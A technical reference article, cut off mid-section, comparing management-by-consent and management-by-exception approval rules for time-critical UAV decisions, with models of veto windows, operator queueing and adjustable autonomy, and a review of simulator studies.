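# Management by consent and management by exception for time-critical UAV decisions

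## The two approval rules and how they differ

Management by consent and management by exception are two rules for sharing a decision between a person and an automated machine. Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and acts only if the operator approves. Under management by exception, the machine carries out the action unless the operator stops it. For uncrewed aerial vehicles (UAVs), the choice matters most when time is short, because the aircraft keeps moving while the person thinks. Airliners, collision-avoidance systems and air-defence weapons use versions of both rules, and much of the evidence comes from these systems.

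### A detour with 20 seconds to decide

A surveillance UAV is flying a planned route at 50 metres per second when its sensors detect an unmapped air-defence radar. The software works out a detour. To stay clear of the threat, the UAV must start the detour within one kilometre, which it will cover in 20 seconds. The operator's screen shows the new route and a countdown.

| The operator | Management by consent | Management by exception |
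|---|---|---|
| agrees, and makes up their mind after 6 seconds | presses Accept; the detour starts at 6 seconds | need not do anything; the detour starts at 20 seconds |
| disagrees, and makes up their mind after 6 seconds | presses Reject, or ignores the request; the UAV keeps its route | must press Reject; the UAV keeps its route |
| does not answer | the UAV keeps its route and flies towards the radar | the detour starts at 20 seconds |

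An operator who answers gets the same route under either rule, but a quick operator who agrees gets the detour 14 seconds sooner under consent, unless the exception screen has an Accept button that ends the wait early. The rules differ most in the bottom row, where the operator doesn't answer and the rule alone determines the route.

An operator who doesn't respond may agree and see no need to say so, may disagree but still be looking for the button, or may be busy with another aircraft. The radio link may also have dropped the answer. Management by consent treats silence as a refusal in all of these cases, while management by exception treats it as approval. Which rule does less harm depends on whether the proposal was right. If the radar is hostile, silence under management by consent may lead to the loss of the aircraft. If the radar belongs to a friendly unit, silence under management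 by exception wastes some fuel and may make the aircraft late.

The veto window is the time the operator has to stop an action after the machine announces it and before the machine executes it. In this example, the window lasts 20 seconds. The timeout is the moment the system stops waiting for the operator's answer, and the default action is what the vehicle does if no answer has come by then.

### Billings's terms and the ten-level scale

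Charles Billings, a NASA researcher who wrote about airliner automation in the early 1990s, introduced the terms "management by consent" and "management by exception" to aviation. His example of consent was the Airbus A320, which would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot took an enabling action. For exception, he cited the flight management computer, which could fly an entire stored route unless the pilots changed it. Billings thought consent was an attractive way to keep pilots aware of what the automation would do next, but said that it had to be informed and that nobody yet knew how to keep it from becoming perfunctory.

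Neither of those examples has a countdown. The veto window has its place in another scheme, the ten-level scale that comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. A level of automation is a position on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic decision and action. Sheridan later shortened the wording, and Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reprints the short version. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then one suggestion, and the person still has to act on it. At levels 8 and 9 the computer acts and reports only if someone asks, or only if its own program calls for a report. At level 10 it takes no account of the person at all. The three levels in between matter here:

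- **Level 5.** The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. The A320's descent worked this way.
- **Level 6.** The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
- **Level 7.** The computer acts and afterwards always informs the person. The MD-11 airliner handled many equipment faults like this: it reconfigured the failed system and then alerted the pilots.

In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell match management by consent to level 5 of automation and management by exception to level 6, and most of the UAV research fits that reading. Their version of management by exception is narrower than Billings's, which includes a flight management computer that gave no separate warning before each turn.

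Inagaki places the important boundary between levels 5 and 6, because the person keeps final authority only up to level 5. Higher levels violate what aviation researchers call human-centred automation, the principle that a person must always have final authority. Inagaki still sees a case for going above level 5. His example is a ground-collision avoidance system for combat aircraft, which first warns the pilot to pull up and then, if the pilot does not respond, takes control and flies the escape manoeuvre. Requiring consent would defeat the system's purpose, because a pilot who has lost consciousness cannot give it.

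The scale also applies separately to different parts of a task. Inagaki follows a common division into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the detour example, the software senses the radar, estimates its reach and picks a route without human approval. The approval rule governs only the last step, so a UAV under management by consent may still be highly automated.

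### Four choices that the labels blur

The labels can be applied loosely. Billings remarked that even a yaw damper, which continuously steadies an aircraft's nose without requiring approval, could count as working by consent because the pilots can switch it off. Under the definitions used here, that is management by exception. A designer avoids this confusion by deciding four things separately.

Management by consent requires the operator to act when they agree with a proposal, while management by exception requires them to act only when they object. If the software makes 100 proposals and 95 are good, a careful operator presses Accept 95 times under consent but Reject only five times under exception. Exception saves many button presses but not necessarily attention, because the operator still has to examine all 100 proposals to find the five bad ones.

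At the highest level of automation in Cummings and Mitchell's simulator, the operator had up to 30 seconds to veto an aircraft's arming or firing of a weapon, using a box that appeared beside the aircraft's timeline. A design that allowed only two seconds would also be at level 6, but few people could read a proposal, judge it and answer in that time. The operator would learn of the action without any real chance to prevent it, much as at level 7.

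An aircraft in flight has no neutral option, because doing nothing means continuing on its present course, which in the example leads towards the radar. The default action, which the UAV takes if nobody answers, can be something other than the proposal or the old route. A UAV with room to circle could hold short of the threat until somebody answers, though this would use fuel and cause delay.

**Some actions can still be stopped after they begin.** *Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs* (Saget, Legras and Coppin, 2008) distinguishes three ways to land a UAV: the operator flies it by remote control, it lands itself and the operator cannot intervene, or it lands itself "with veto", meaning that the operator can disconnect the autopilot and take over. This veto does not depend on a countdown before the landing. The detour is similar, because an operator who notices the mistake half a minute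 late can order the UAV back to its route. A missile launch may not be correctable in this way. The makers of the MD-11 did not fully automate any task that could irreversibly affect the aircraft's ability to complete its mission.

The level numbers do not measure these differences. At level 7, an operator who learns of a detour just after it starts may have more practical control than an operator at level 6 who gets three seconds to veto a weapon release.

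The default action needs the most care because the screen may not show it. Two control stations could show the same message, the same 20-second countdown and Accept and Reject buttons that work the same way. If the operator doesn't respond in time, the first station aborts the proposal and the UAV keeps its route, while the second lets the proposal proceed and the UAV turns. An operator who answered every request would not discover the difference until a request went unanswered. The first station uses management by consent with a time limit, and the second uses management by exception, even though it has an Accept button. A message such as "Detour starts in 12 seconds unless rejected" would remove the ambiguity.

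Consent also needs a time limit because a proposal can become outdated. If the request stayed on the screen indefinitely, an operator could press Accept after 40 seconds and send the UAV onto a detour that no longer clears the radar. An "abort" timeout withdraws the proposal before that can happen.

The buttons match the rules in the system's logic, but people may still behave differently once they know the default. Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues (2007) warn in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* that management by exception makes automation bias more likely. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without looking for evidence against it. How strongly the rule itself produces this bias is a question for the simulator experiments.

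### The operator as supervisor

Both rules assume supervisory control, in which a computer controls the aircraft and the operator gives the computer commands from time to time and monitors the information it sends back. According to Cummings and colleagues, all the UAVs in the US military inventory in 2007 worked this way to some degree.

The control of a UAV can be described as three nested loops. The innermost loop, flight, keeps the aircraft stable and pointed where it should go. The next loop, navigation, covers waypoints, arrival times, threats and no-fly zones. In the outermost loop, the mission, someone interprets what the sensors show and decides what to do about it. A fourth task, monitoring the health of the aircraft's systems, runs alongside the loops. Each outer loop depends on those inside it, so an aircraft that cannot hold its attitude cannot follow a route, and one that cannot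 follow a route cannot carry out its mission.

An approval step makes no sense in the flight loop, where corrections come too fast for anyone to review. It belongs in navigation and mission decisions, which can affect each other. The detour is a navigation proposal, for example, but the best reason to refuse it may come from the mission. In Cummings and Mitchell's scenario, a UAV might have only a short period to strike a target because friendly forces could be in the area at all other times. A detour that avoids the radar could make the aircraft miss that period, so the operator may be right to refuse it even if the software is right about the radar.

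For the same reason, the statement that a UAV "operates at level 5" conveys little. Cummings and Mitchell criticize earlier experiments for assigning a single level to the whole aircraft, which left it unclear which loop's automation had helped or hurt.

Supervision also changes the mistakes people make. An error of commission is a wrong action carried out, such as a strike on a cancelled target. An error of omission is a needed action or veto that does not come in time. Olson (2001) reviews research on airliner cockpits in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* and reports that errors of commission have become less common as computers have taken over direct control, while errors of omission have become more common. Olson gives no figures for this general trend, but a plausible explanation is that a pilot who no longer moves the controls has fewer chances to move them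 wrongly and more chances to fail to step in on time.

An operator who stays silent in the detour example can cause either kind of error. If the radar is hostile and the UAV needs consent, it does not make the detour it needs, which is an error of omission. If the radar is friendly and the UAV acts unless vetoed, it flies a detour it should not have flown. This is an error of commission, but it began with an omission, since the operator did not veto the detour. That matters when investigators assign blame, because the operator did nothing and the system worked as designed.

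An operator who is present and careful can also fail to object to a bad proposal because they don't notice what is wrong with it. Olson cites a flight-simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page containing the evidence of an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

### Several aircraft, one operator

An alert operator might answer most requests from a single UAV. But in 2007 the Pentagon was already looking for ways to let one person control several aircraft, at a time when a Predator or a Shadow, two UAVs then in wide use, needed a crew of two. Cummings and colleagues point out that this is difficult under management by consent, because every added aircraft brings more requests that only the operator can clear, until the operator has no attention left.

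An operator can be overloaded even when the average workload is not high. If three UAVs meet the same radar at the same moment, each with a 20-second window, and the operator needs eight seconds per decision, the operator answers the first at 8 seconds and the second at 16. The third answer would come at 24 seconds, four seconds after the timeout, so the third UAV takes the default action even though the operator worked steadily and made no mistake.

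Requests also tend to arrive together, because one event often triggers several. Saget and colleagues describe a prototype in which one person supervises about a dozen small UAVs guarding a simulated airbase. On a routine patrol, the operator mostly watches. During a coordinated intrusion, several alarms go off within a short time, many of the UAVs leave their patrol to chase intruders, and the operator focuses mostly on the chase. If a UAV still on patrol then sent a request, it might well time out before the operator read it.

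## Models of when to wait, act or time out

Comparing the two rules requires putting a value on requests that go unanswered. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses expected values to choose whether a person or a machine should watch for failures, weighing each one's misses and false alarms by how serious those errors are and how often failures occur. The comparison below also uses expected values, but to choose whether the UAV should act when a request goes unanswered. It is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented.

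### What an unanswered request is worth

Suppose a proposal is right with probability p. Compared with staying on the present course, carrying out a right proposal brings a benefit B and carrying out a wrong one does harm H. For the detour around the radar, B is mostly the reduced risk of losing the aircraft, and H is wasted fuel and delay. The operator decides within the time limit with probability F, and a decision made in time is correct with probability a.

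Under management by consent, the expected value per proposal is

consent = F[paB − (1−p)(1−a)H]

Management by exception gains the same amount from the proposals that the operator judges in time. It also carries out all the others, so

exception − consent = (1−F)[pB − (1−p)H]

The operator's accuracy cancels out. The bracket is the expected value of carrying out a proposal that nobody has checked. Management by exception does better when this value is positive, and management by consent does better when it is negative. F only affects how much the choice of rule matters. If the operator answers 99% of requests, the choice affects one proposal in a hundred.

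With p = 0.95 and B = 1, if a wrong action does ten times as much harm as a right one does good (H = 10), the bracket is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, and management by exception does better. If H = 100, the bracket is 0.95 − 5 = −4.05, and management by consent does better. The two rules do equally well at p = H/(H+B), which is about 91% for H = 10 and 99% for H = 100. Software that is right 95% of the time is therefore reliable enough to act when the operator does not reply if H = 10, but not if H = 100.

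The relevant p is the reliability of the proposals that go unanswered, which may be lower than the average. A burst of alarms can overload the operator and disrupt the sensors at the same time. If p then falls to 0.85, the bracket for H = 10 becomes 0.85 − 1.50 = −0.65, and consent is the better rule even though the software's proposals are right 95% of the time overall.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz) derives an equivalent threshold for an office assistant. The program, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted help scheduling a meeting. If its only options were to act or do nothing, it would act above the break-even probability. Because LookOut could also ask first, it had two thresholds. It did nothing below the lower one, asked between them, and acted without asking above the upper one. In this report's terms, asking was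 consent with an "abort" timeout, because LookOut withdrew an ignored question after a delay that depended on the estimated probability.

Asking people interrupts them, and their answers can be wrong. Suppose p = 0.99 and H = 10, and an operator who is correct 90% of the time judges 1,000 proposals. The operator stops nine of the ten bad ones, which prevents 90 units of harm, but also rejects 99 of the 990 good ones, which loses 99 units of benefit. In this example, the operator's veto causes a net loss of 9 units.

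### If the veto makes the operator less careful

So far the operator judges equally well under both rules. The earlier warning that exception encourages automation bias is a reason to doubt this, and simulator experiments, which come in the next section, bear on how large the effect is. Let exception lower the operator's accuracy by δ. Each additional mistake forfeits B if the proposal was right and causes H if it was wrong, so the comparison becomes

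exception − consent = (1−F)[pB − (1−p)H] − F·δ·[pB + (1−p)H]

With F = 0.8, p = 0.95, B = 1 and H = 10, the first term is 0.09 and the second is 1.16δ. A loss of five percentage points (δ = 0.05) makes the second term 0.058, so management by exception is ahead by 0.032. A loss of ten points makes it 0.116, so management by consent is ahead by 0.026. The two are equal at a loss of just under eight points.

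F now affects which mode is better, as well as how much the choice matters. An operator who answers 95% of requests gains little from management by exception, and lower accuracy affects more of their decisions, so a loss of only 1.6 points favours consent. For an operator who answers half of the requests, the loss would have to reach 31 points. The case for exception is therefore weakest when the operator has time to answer nearly every request.

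Automation bias makes an operator let more wrong proposals through but not reject more right ones, whereas these figures treat it as a general loss of accuracy. The loss is then only F·δ·(1−p)H, or 0.4δ with the same numbers, where δ is now the additional share of wrong proposals that the operator misses. Management by exception remains the better choice until δ reaches 22.5 percentage points. An experiment has to report missed wrong proposals and rejected right ones separately before its results can be used in the formula.

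### How a queue uses up the veto window

F depends partly on how many requests compete for the operator's attention. The simplest queueing model treats the operator as a single server and assumes that:

- requests arrive independently at a steady average rate;
- handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few long ones;
- the operator takes requests in order of arrival and has no other work;
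- a request whose time has run out stays in the queue, and the operator still handles it.

If λ requests arrive per second and the operator can handle μ per second, the share handled within w seconds of arrival is 1 − e^(−(μ−λ)w). The table uses a mean handling time of 10 seconds (μ = 0.1) and a 30-second window (w = 30). These numbers are also illustrative. A later section covers measured response times.

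| | One request per 20 s | One request per 12.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the operator's time needed to handle every request | 50% | 80% |
| Mean time from request to decision | 20 s | 50 s |
| Decided within 30 s, if expired requests stay in the queue | 78% | 45% |
| Decided within 30 s, if the system deletes expired requests | 87% | 80% |

An operator with no queue would decide 95% of requests in time. At one request per 12.5 seconds, the operator still has spare time on average, but more than half of the answers come too late. In the first comparison, with H = 10, these late answers raise the advantage of management by exception from 0.10 to 0.25 per proposal. With H = 100, they raise the advantage of management by consent from 0.90 to 2.22. A heavier workload increases the advantage of whichever rule was already better, provided the operator is equally accurate under both.

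The last row of the table changes the fourth assumption so that the system deletes each request after 30 seconds, even if the operator is still working on it. The operator then spends no time on expired requests, and at the faster rate the share decided in time rises from 45% to 80%. (The operator is idle for a share I = 1/[1 + (λ/(μ−λ))(1 − e^(−(μ−λ)w))] of the time and decides μ(1−I)/λ of the requests.) A designer might still want to list expired requests elsewhere, because an operator can sometimes reverse an action that has already started.

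Small savings in handling time also matter when the operator is close to the limit. If management by exception spares the operator some button presses and cuts the mean handling time from 10 seconds to 8, the share of requests decided in time at the faster rate rises from 45% to 74%, even with expired requests still in the queue. F would then be higher under exception than under consent, contrary to the assumption in the first comparison.

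Real operators differ from the model in ways that mostly lower F. Requests often arrive in bunches, as they did during the simulated airbase intrusion. People also work faster or slower depending on their workload. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) surveys models in which a server's speed depends on how busy it has recently been. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. The 80% column is above that level, so its figures are probably too high.

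Handling tasks in the order they arrive is not always best either. In *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013), the operator takes tasks in order, but each task loses value while it waits, and software advises the operator how long to spend on each. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, let a controller choose the order for several software agents that share one person. They prove that a policy cannot be optimal if it treats each task separately, because answering one question delays all the others. In 864 synthetic cases, a policy that estimated how pairs of tasks delay each other reduced losses by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The agents can also keep looking for the answer and withdraw a question if they find it. A UAV could likewise withdraw its question if a second sensor reading identified the radar as friendly.

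A team that already runs a system can measure F instead of modelling it. *SecODD* (2026), a framework for automated cyber defence, defines the probability of a qualified override within a time limit as a quantity that an auditor can check. It estimates this probability from acknowledgement logs, the availability of the override channel and confirmation that someone was on call. UAV control stations have equivalents of all three.

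### Requests that nobody notices

A queueing model assumes that the operator knows a request is waiting. Cummings and Mitchell's model of operator capacity drops that assumption. It starts from an older formula for "fan-out", the number of vehicles one person can control. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back to an acceptable level:

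fan-out = NT/IT + 1

If a UAV can fly alone for 100 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the operator can deal with five others in the meantime, which makes six in total. But the formula assumes that the operator turns to each vehicle the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add wait time (WT) to the denominator:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

An average wait of 30 seconds reduces the capacity in this example from six UAVs to three. Wait time has two parts. A vehicle may wait in a queue while the operator helps another, or because the operator has not realized that anything is wrong, which Cummings and Mitchell call a loss of situation awareness.

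Cummings and Mitchell estimated these times in a simulator in which 12 operators each supervised four UAVs attacking air defences. Each operator used one of four levels of decision support, from a text table up to management by exception with the 30-second veto described earlier. Each completed two half-hour sessions, with seven unexpected changes of plan in one and 13 in the other. Cummings and Mitchell recorded a queueing wait when an operator finished with one UAV and went straight to another that needed help. They recorded a loss of awareness when a UAV needed help while the operator was doing nothing.

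Most of the delay came from problems the operator hadn't noticed, with a mean wait of 264 seconds from lost awareness compared with 35 seconds in queues. In the busier sessions, wait times reduced the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the decision support. The reduction was smallest under management by exception, but the operator still had to notice when a UAV was heading into a threat area or needed a new plan.

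These percentages are rough, since only three people used each level of support and the simulation ran several times faster than real time. Cummings and Mitchell also present the formula as an upper limit on how many UAVs a person can handle, rather than a prediction. Even so, the awareness delays are large enough to suggest that the queueing figures for F are optimistic. If the operator overlooks one request in ten until it is too late, 78% falls to about 70%. A more noticeable alert might recover those requests, but a better queueing order would not.

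Averages also omit what each vehicle was doing while it waited. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, by Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, therefore replaces them with four probability distributions estimated from logs. Two describe how a vehicle's state changes with and without the operator's attention, one describes how long the operator takes to move on to another vehicle, and one describes which vehicle the operator picks. For teams without decision support, a simulation drawing on all four closely reproduced the number of objects that volunteers collected in a search-and-rescue game, but it somewhat overestimated the number of vehicles lost from teams of six and eight. Crandall and colleagues traced this error to having too few logged examples of how operators chose between vehicles in large teams. This approach needs far more data than the fan-out formula, and the data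 must come from a working system.

### Asking, waiting and taking the decision back

These models all fix the rule and the time limit in advance. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002), the machine calculates both for each case. The work grew out of Electric Elves, which gave members of a research group software assistants called Fridays. A Friday rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user for presentations. It often had to decide whether to ask the user or act alone, for example when the user seemed likely to be late for a meeting.

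The first version learned from examples which decisions to hand to the user. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, and colleagues sat in meeting rooms waiting for an answer that never came. The developers then added a fixed timeout: if the user did not respond within five minutes, the Friday decided for itself. This helped, but the system still failed badly in everyday use:

- One Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from its training examples.
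- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the timeout forced it to choose.
- A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation that he did not want to give, again after a timeout.

Consent without a time limit risks an indefinite wait. The default action caused the second and fourth failures, which are errors of commission. The five-minute limit was the same for trivial and consequential decisions, regardless of how likely the Friday was to get them right.

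Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that the machine follows until somebody makes the decision. In their notation, H gives the decision to the human and A lets the agent decide. H(5)A means "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then decide alone". This resembles management by exception with a five-minute veto window, although the user could choose among several answers instead of vetoing one. A third step, D, gains time by changing the arrangements with other people, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes. HDHA means "ask, postpone, ask again, then decide alone". For a UAV, D could mean circling outside the radar's range.

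The value of a strategy depends on the expected quality of each party's decision, how likely the person is to answer at each moment, how the penalty for waiting grows, and the penalty for any postponement. For "ask, then act at time T", the calculation takes each moment before T and multiplies the chance that the person answers then by the quality of the answer minus the penalty for the wait so far. It sums these products, then adds the chance of no answer by T multiplied by the quality of the machine's decision minus the penalty for waiting until T. Scerri and colleagues note that the designer can find the best T by differentiating this expression.

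In a simple case, the person has a constant chance r of answering in each second, and their decision is better than the machine's by an amount Q. The machine should keep waiting as long as rQ is greater than the penalty for waiting one more second. Suppose r = 0.1 (a mean response time of 10 seconds), Q = 0.4, and the total penalty for waiting t seconds is 0.001t², which rises by about 0.002t per second. The penalty for one more second reaches rQ = 0.04 at 20 seconds, so the machine should take over then.

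If the operator is busier and takes 20 seconds on average, r halves and the best time to take over falls to 10 seconds. The slower operator should get less time because each additional second is less likely to bring an answer. But people need a few seconds to read a request, so their chance of answering is not constant from the start, and a window shorter than the reading time would make the request useless.

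By the same reasoning, the machine should never take over if the loss from waiting rises at a steady rate and the chance of an answer stays constant. The trade-off is then the same every second, so if asking was worthwhile at first, continuing to wait is too. A timeout that hands the decision to the machine makes sense only if something changes as time passes, usually that the loss starts to rise faster. The detour meets this condition because the UAV loses nothing by waiting until it approaches the point where it can no longer avoid the radar.

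Buying time pays off mainly when the chance of an answer is neither very low nor very high. If the user is unlikely to answer anyway, the postponement is wasted, and if the user is about to answer, it is unnecessary. The calculated values for three meeting situations show this:

| Situation | Act at once | Ask, then act | Ask, postpone, then act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
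| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

Users took about five minutes to answer at their desks and an hour on a handheld device. Postponing made almost no difference when the user was in the office and made matters worse when the user was away. For the large meeting, asking was no better than acting at once. Asking and then waiting indefinitely had by far the lowest value in every situation, because the model used an exponentially growing penalty for waiting.

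The working system used a Markov decision process to find its strategies, which looks ahead over the possible states and chooses the action with the best expected result in each. It penalized mistaken cancellations heavily and ruled out a fourth postponement. It also let users set fixed limits. For example, they could forbid a Friday from acting alone in the last five minutes before a meeting, which required consent for that decision regardless of the calculated strategy.

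Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and the Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. None of the four failures recurred after the new method replaced the old one. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison in one research group, and the developers were among the users. Some people also began arriving a minute or two early so that their Friday would not treat them as late and postpone the meeting. The method depends on good estimates of response times and costs, which are easier to get in a routine office than in a mission against an adversary.

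Scerri and colleagues also tested whether such strategies were needed only in their own office. They generated random teams of 3 to 25 decision-makers, each including a machine that answered instantly but less well than the others. In 70% of cases, the best strategy handed over control more than once. When waiting did little harm, the best strategy was usually to give the decision to the best decision-maker and wait. When the harm grew quickly, it was usually to give that person a brief chance to decide and then let the machine act. This second pattern resembles management by exception with a short veto window.

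### Authorization that arrives after the evidence expires

A decision can have a deadline because the information behind a proposal becomes too old to act on, as well as because a vehicle is approaching a threat. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) simulates this for a system that defends a stretch of coast against small drones. Radar and radio sensors detect an intruder, and a camera confirms it. A human supervisor must then authorize the response, in which one UAV intercepts the intruder and a ground vehicle observes it. This is management by consent, and a mission starts only if the threat report and the authorization are both valid at the same time.

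Each confirmed threat report was valid for 10 seconds. The camera kept renewing it while the intruder crossed its field of view, which took about 8.5 seconds, so the system had a valid threat report for about 18.5 seconds. Borghoff and colleagues delayed the supervisor's approval by set amounts and ran each delay 20 times. A mission started in every run with delays of 0, 5 and 10 seconds, but in none with a delay of 20 seconds, because the threat report had expired by the time the supervisor approved.

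Under an "abort" timeout, the lifetime of the data therefore limits the time available for a decision, even if the screen shows no countdown. Borghoff and colleagues recommend setting that lifetime based on both the expected decision time and how often the sensors report. A longer lifetime gives the supervisor more time, but it also lets the system act on older information. The simulated intruder flew at 6 metres per second, so it could be 60 metres from its last confirmed position when a report with a 10-second lifetime expired, or 120 metres away if the lifetime were 20 seconds.

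An approval needs an expiry time too. In this system, an authorization lasted 15 seconds and could release more than one mission against the same target. An early version of the software treated each release as a new task for the nearest UAV, so the supervisor's approval of a response to one intruder became several separate orders. As the intruder moved, two UAVs received the same job, flew to the same point and collided. Borghoff and colleagues fixed the fault by assigning each target only once.

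The simulation used a scripted supervisor, so it shows where the cut-off is but not how many people would meet it. The queueing model gives a rough estimate. With a mean handling time of 10 seconds, an idle operator would answer within 18.5 seconds about 84% of the time. This falls to 60% at one request every 20 seconds and to 31% at one every 12.5 seconds.

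## Simulator experiments with one operator and several UAVs

The models take the operator's accuracy as an input. Since 2002, researchers have tried to measure it by having volunteers work at simulated control stations under different approval rules. The results favour consent in one experiment, favour exception in another on most measures but not on wrong strikes, and show almost no difference in accuracy in two others.

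### An early result in favour of consent

In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002), twelve participants supervised one, two or four simulated UAVs that were searching for targets. They worked under manual control, consent and exception, with a decision aid that was right either every time or 95% of the time. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, summarize the result as a clear performance advantage for consent over manual control and exception. Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, adds that consent led to more efficient missions than exception and to better situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is happening and about to happen.

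These summaries don't give the length of the veto window or the size of the advantage. A window of a few seconds would have made management by exception little different from level 7. With a window of a minute, an advantage for management by consent would be more surprising, because people would have had time to answer nearly every proposal under either rule. The decision aid was also 95% correct, so only one proposal in 20 was wrong, and the 12 people probably had few chances to show whether they would catch a mistake.

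Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues ran a follow-up, *Exploring Automation Issues in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2004), but later researchers disagree about what it found. Cummings and Mitchell report no difference this time between management by consent and management by exception, while Reynolds reports that management by exception led to higher workload and poorer performance. The two accounts cannot both be right about overall performance, so the follow-up does little to strengthen or weaken the 2002 result.

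### The MIT strike mission

The wait times in the previous section came from an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that compared four levels of decision support. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a technical report for Boeing, describes the experiment at length, and Cummings and Mitchell's article does so more briefly. Nine of the 12 participants were officers in training or on active duty, and nine had some flying experience, but none had operated a military UAV. Each had 90 minutes to two hours of training.

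In each half-hour session, the UAVs flew a prepared plan to attack 19 targets. At each target, a UAV had 10 seconds to start arming its weapon on schedule and then 20 seconds to fire. The levels differed in what the screen showed and in who fired:

| Name | Level of automation | What the screen added | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | a text table of deadlines and arrival times | the operator |
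| Passive | 2 | a colour-coded timeline instead of the table | the operator |
| Active | 4 | the timeline, plus warnings of busy periods and advice on which deadlines to postpone | the operator |
| Super-active | 6 | the timeline, plus a veto box with a countdown | the software, unless the operator stopped it |

The super-active level is management by exception. Operators at this level still had to change the UAVs' routes when the plan changed and decide whether each strike was appropriate.

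The 30-second veto window almost certainly lasted the full 30 seconds, not seven or eight, although the simulation ran about four times faster than real time. Mitchell and colleagues compressed the mission by making the simulated UAVs fly faster, without speeding up the clock. Their software saved screenshots about every two minutes, and in the session they reproduce, the mission-clock times on those screenshots are also two minutes apart on average. With a faster clock, they would have been about eight minutes apart.

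#### What the scores reward

Operators received a score between 0 and 1,000 for each session. They gained points for destroying the right targets and for photographing the damage where the plan required it. They lost points for striking the wrong targets, flying into enemy fire and bringing aircraft home late.

Operators scored about equally well with all four levels of support in the quieter session, which had fewer changes of plan. In the busier session, they scored significantly higher with management by exception than with the active level, but not significantly higher than with the manual or passive levels. Over both sessions, the effect of the level of support on scores was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.076, where the usual threshold is 0.05). Management by exception also had the shortest total wait time. The difference was clear compared with the manual level (p = 0.022)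 and borderline compared with the active and passive levels (p = 0.053 and 0.078).

According to the summary of the Boeing report, exception performed best on several measures, and it did on these averages. But the result depends on how heavily the experimenters penalized mistakes. A wrong strike lost 45 points, the value of an average target. In the notation of the previous section, the score set H equal to B, so an unchecked strike would raise the expected score whenever it was more likely right than wrong. A commander would probably choose a much larger H. If the penalty had been ten times the value of an average target, a single wrong strike would have wiped out about 40% of the points available in a session. Mitchell and colleagues accept that bombing the wrong target is probably far worse than missing one, and they list the consequences of delays and errors as a subject for later work.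 They thought the passive timeline offered the best trade-off because it was the only level without a major drawback.

The default action at the other three levels also made management by exception look better. A UAV that reached a target circled there until the operator gave it a command, even after the deadline for firing had passed. The first version of Electric Elves had the same flaw. In the UAV experiment, one overloaded operator left a UAV circling for more than seven minutes, and it missed its three remaining targets. Another tried to keep all four aircraft going and left one circling for nearly five minutes before noticing that it had stopped following the plan. An "abort" timeout that sent the UAV on to its next target would have removed much of this delay without giving the software authority to fire. The experiment did not include such a design, so its results don't show how much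 of the benefit came from automatic firing and how much came from not waiting indefinitely for the operator.

These two operators also behaved unlike the operator in the queueing model, who takes every request in turn. When people give up on an aircraft, all of its requests go unanswered, and the default action determines everything it does for several minutes.

#### Situation awareness and spare attention

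Operators using management by exception understood the current state of the mission better than the others, but they were no better at predicting what would happen next. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that these operators had more time to watch the map because the software did the firing, but were less involved in planning ahead.

The advantage is hard to interpret because of how the experimenters measured awareness. They sent participants 12 questions per session through a chat window, such as how many targets had deadlines in the next five minutes. The answers did not agree with a second scale based on observers' ratings, so the Boeing report uses only the ratings. Cummings and Mitchell give the same p-values but attribute them to the chat questions.

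On the observers' scale, the score for understanding the current situation depended on how long UAVs circled at missed or cancelled targets and how often they flew into enemy fire without the operator stepping in. Software that fires on time will reduce the circling regardless of what the operator understands, so part of the advantage may come from the automation.

The time operators took to answer chat questions also measured their spare attention, since a person with more of it answers sooner. Operators under management by exception took about as long to answer as manual operators, and longer than operators at the passive and active levels. Mitchell and colleagues had expected management by exception to leave operators with the most spare attention. Their explanation is that operators who no longer armed and fired had to work harder to keep track of what the UAVs were doing.

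#### Wrong strikes and automation bias

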